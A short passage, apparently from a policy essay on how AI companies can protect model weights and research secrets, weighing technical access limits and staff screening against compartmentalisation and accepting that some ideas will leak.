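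Technical limits apply to everyone, whatever their origin or opinions, and don't require anyone to read private messages or judge an employee's loyalty. If a company has 5,000 staff and only the 50 who can override the limits need intensive checks, the other 99 per cent avoid most of the burden.

The strongest hardware protections are still under development, so companies can't buy them yet. These protections also do little to secure algorithmic insights.

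A company can protect weights by combining strict limits with close screening of a few people. For research secrets, it has to choose between slowing its own work with compartments and accepting that some ideas will leak. Many insights lose their value within months as competitors discover them independently, so accepting leaks is probably better for most of them. The exceptions are the few techniques that would give a rival a lasting advantage or make a dangerous model much easier to build.
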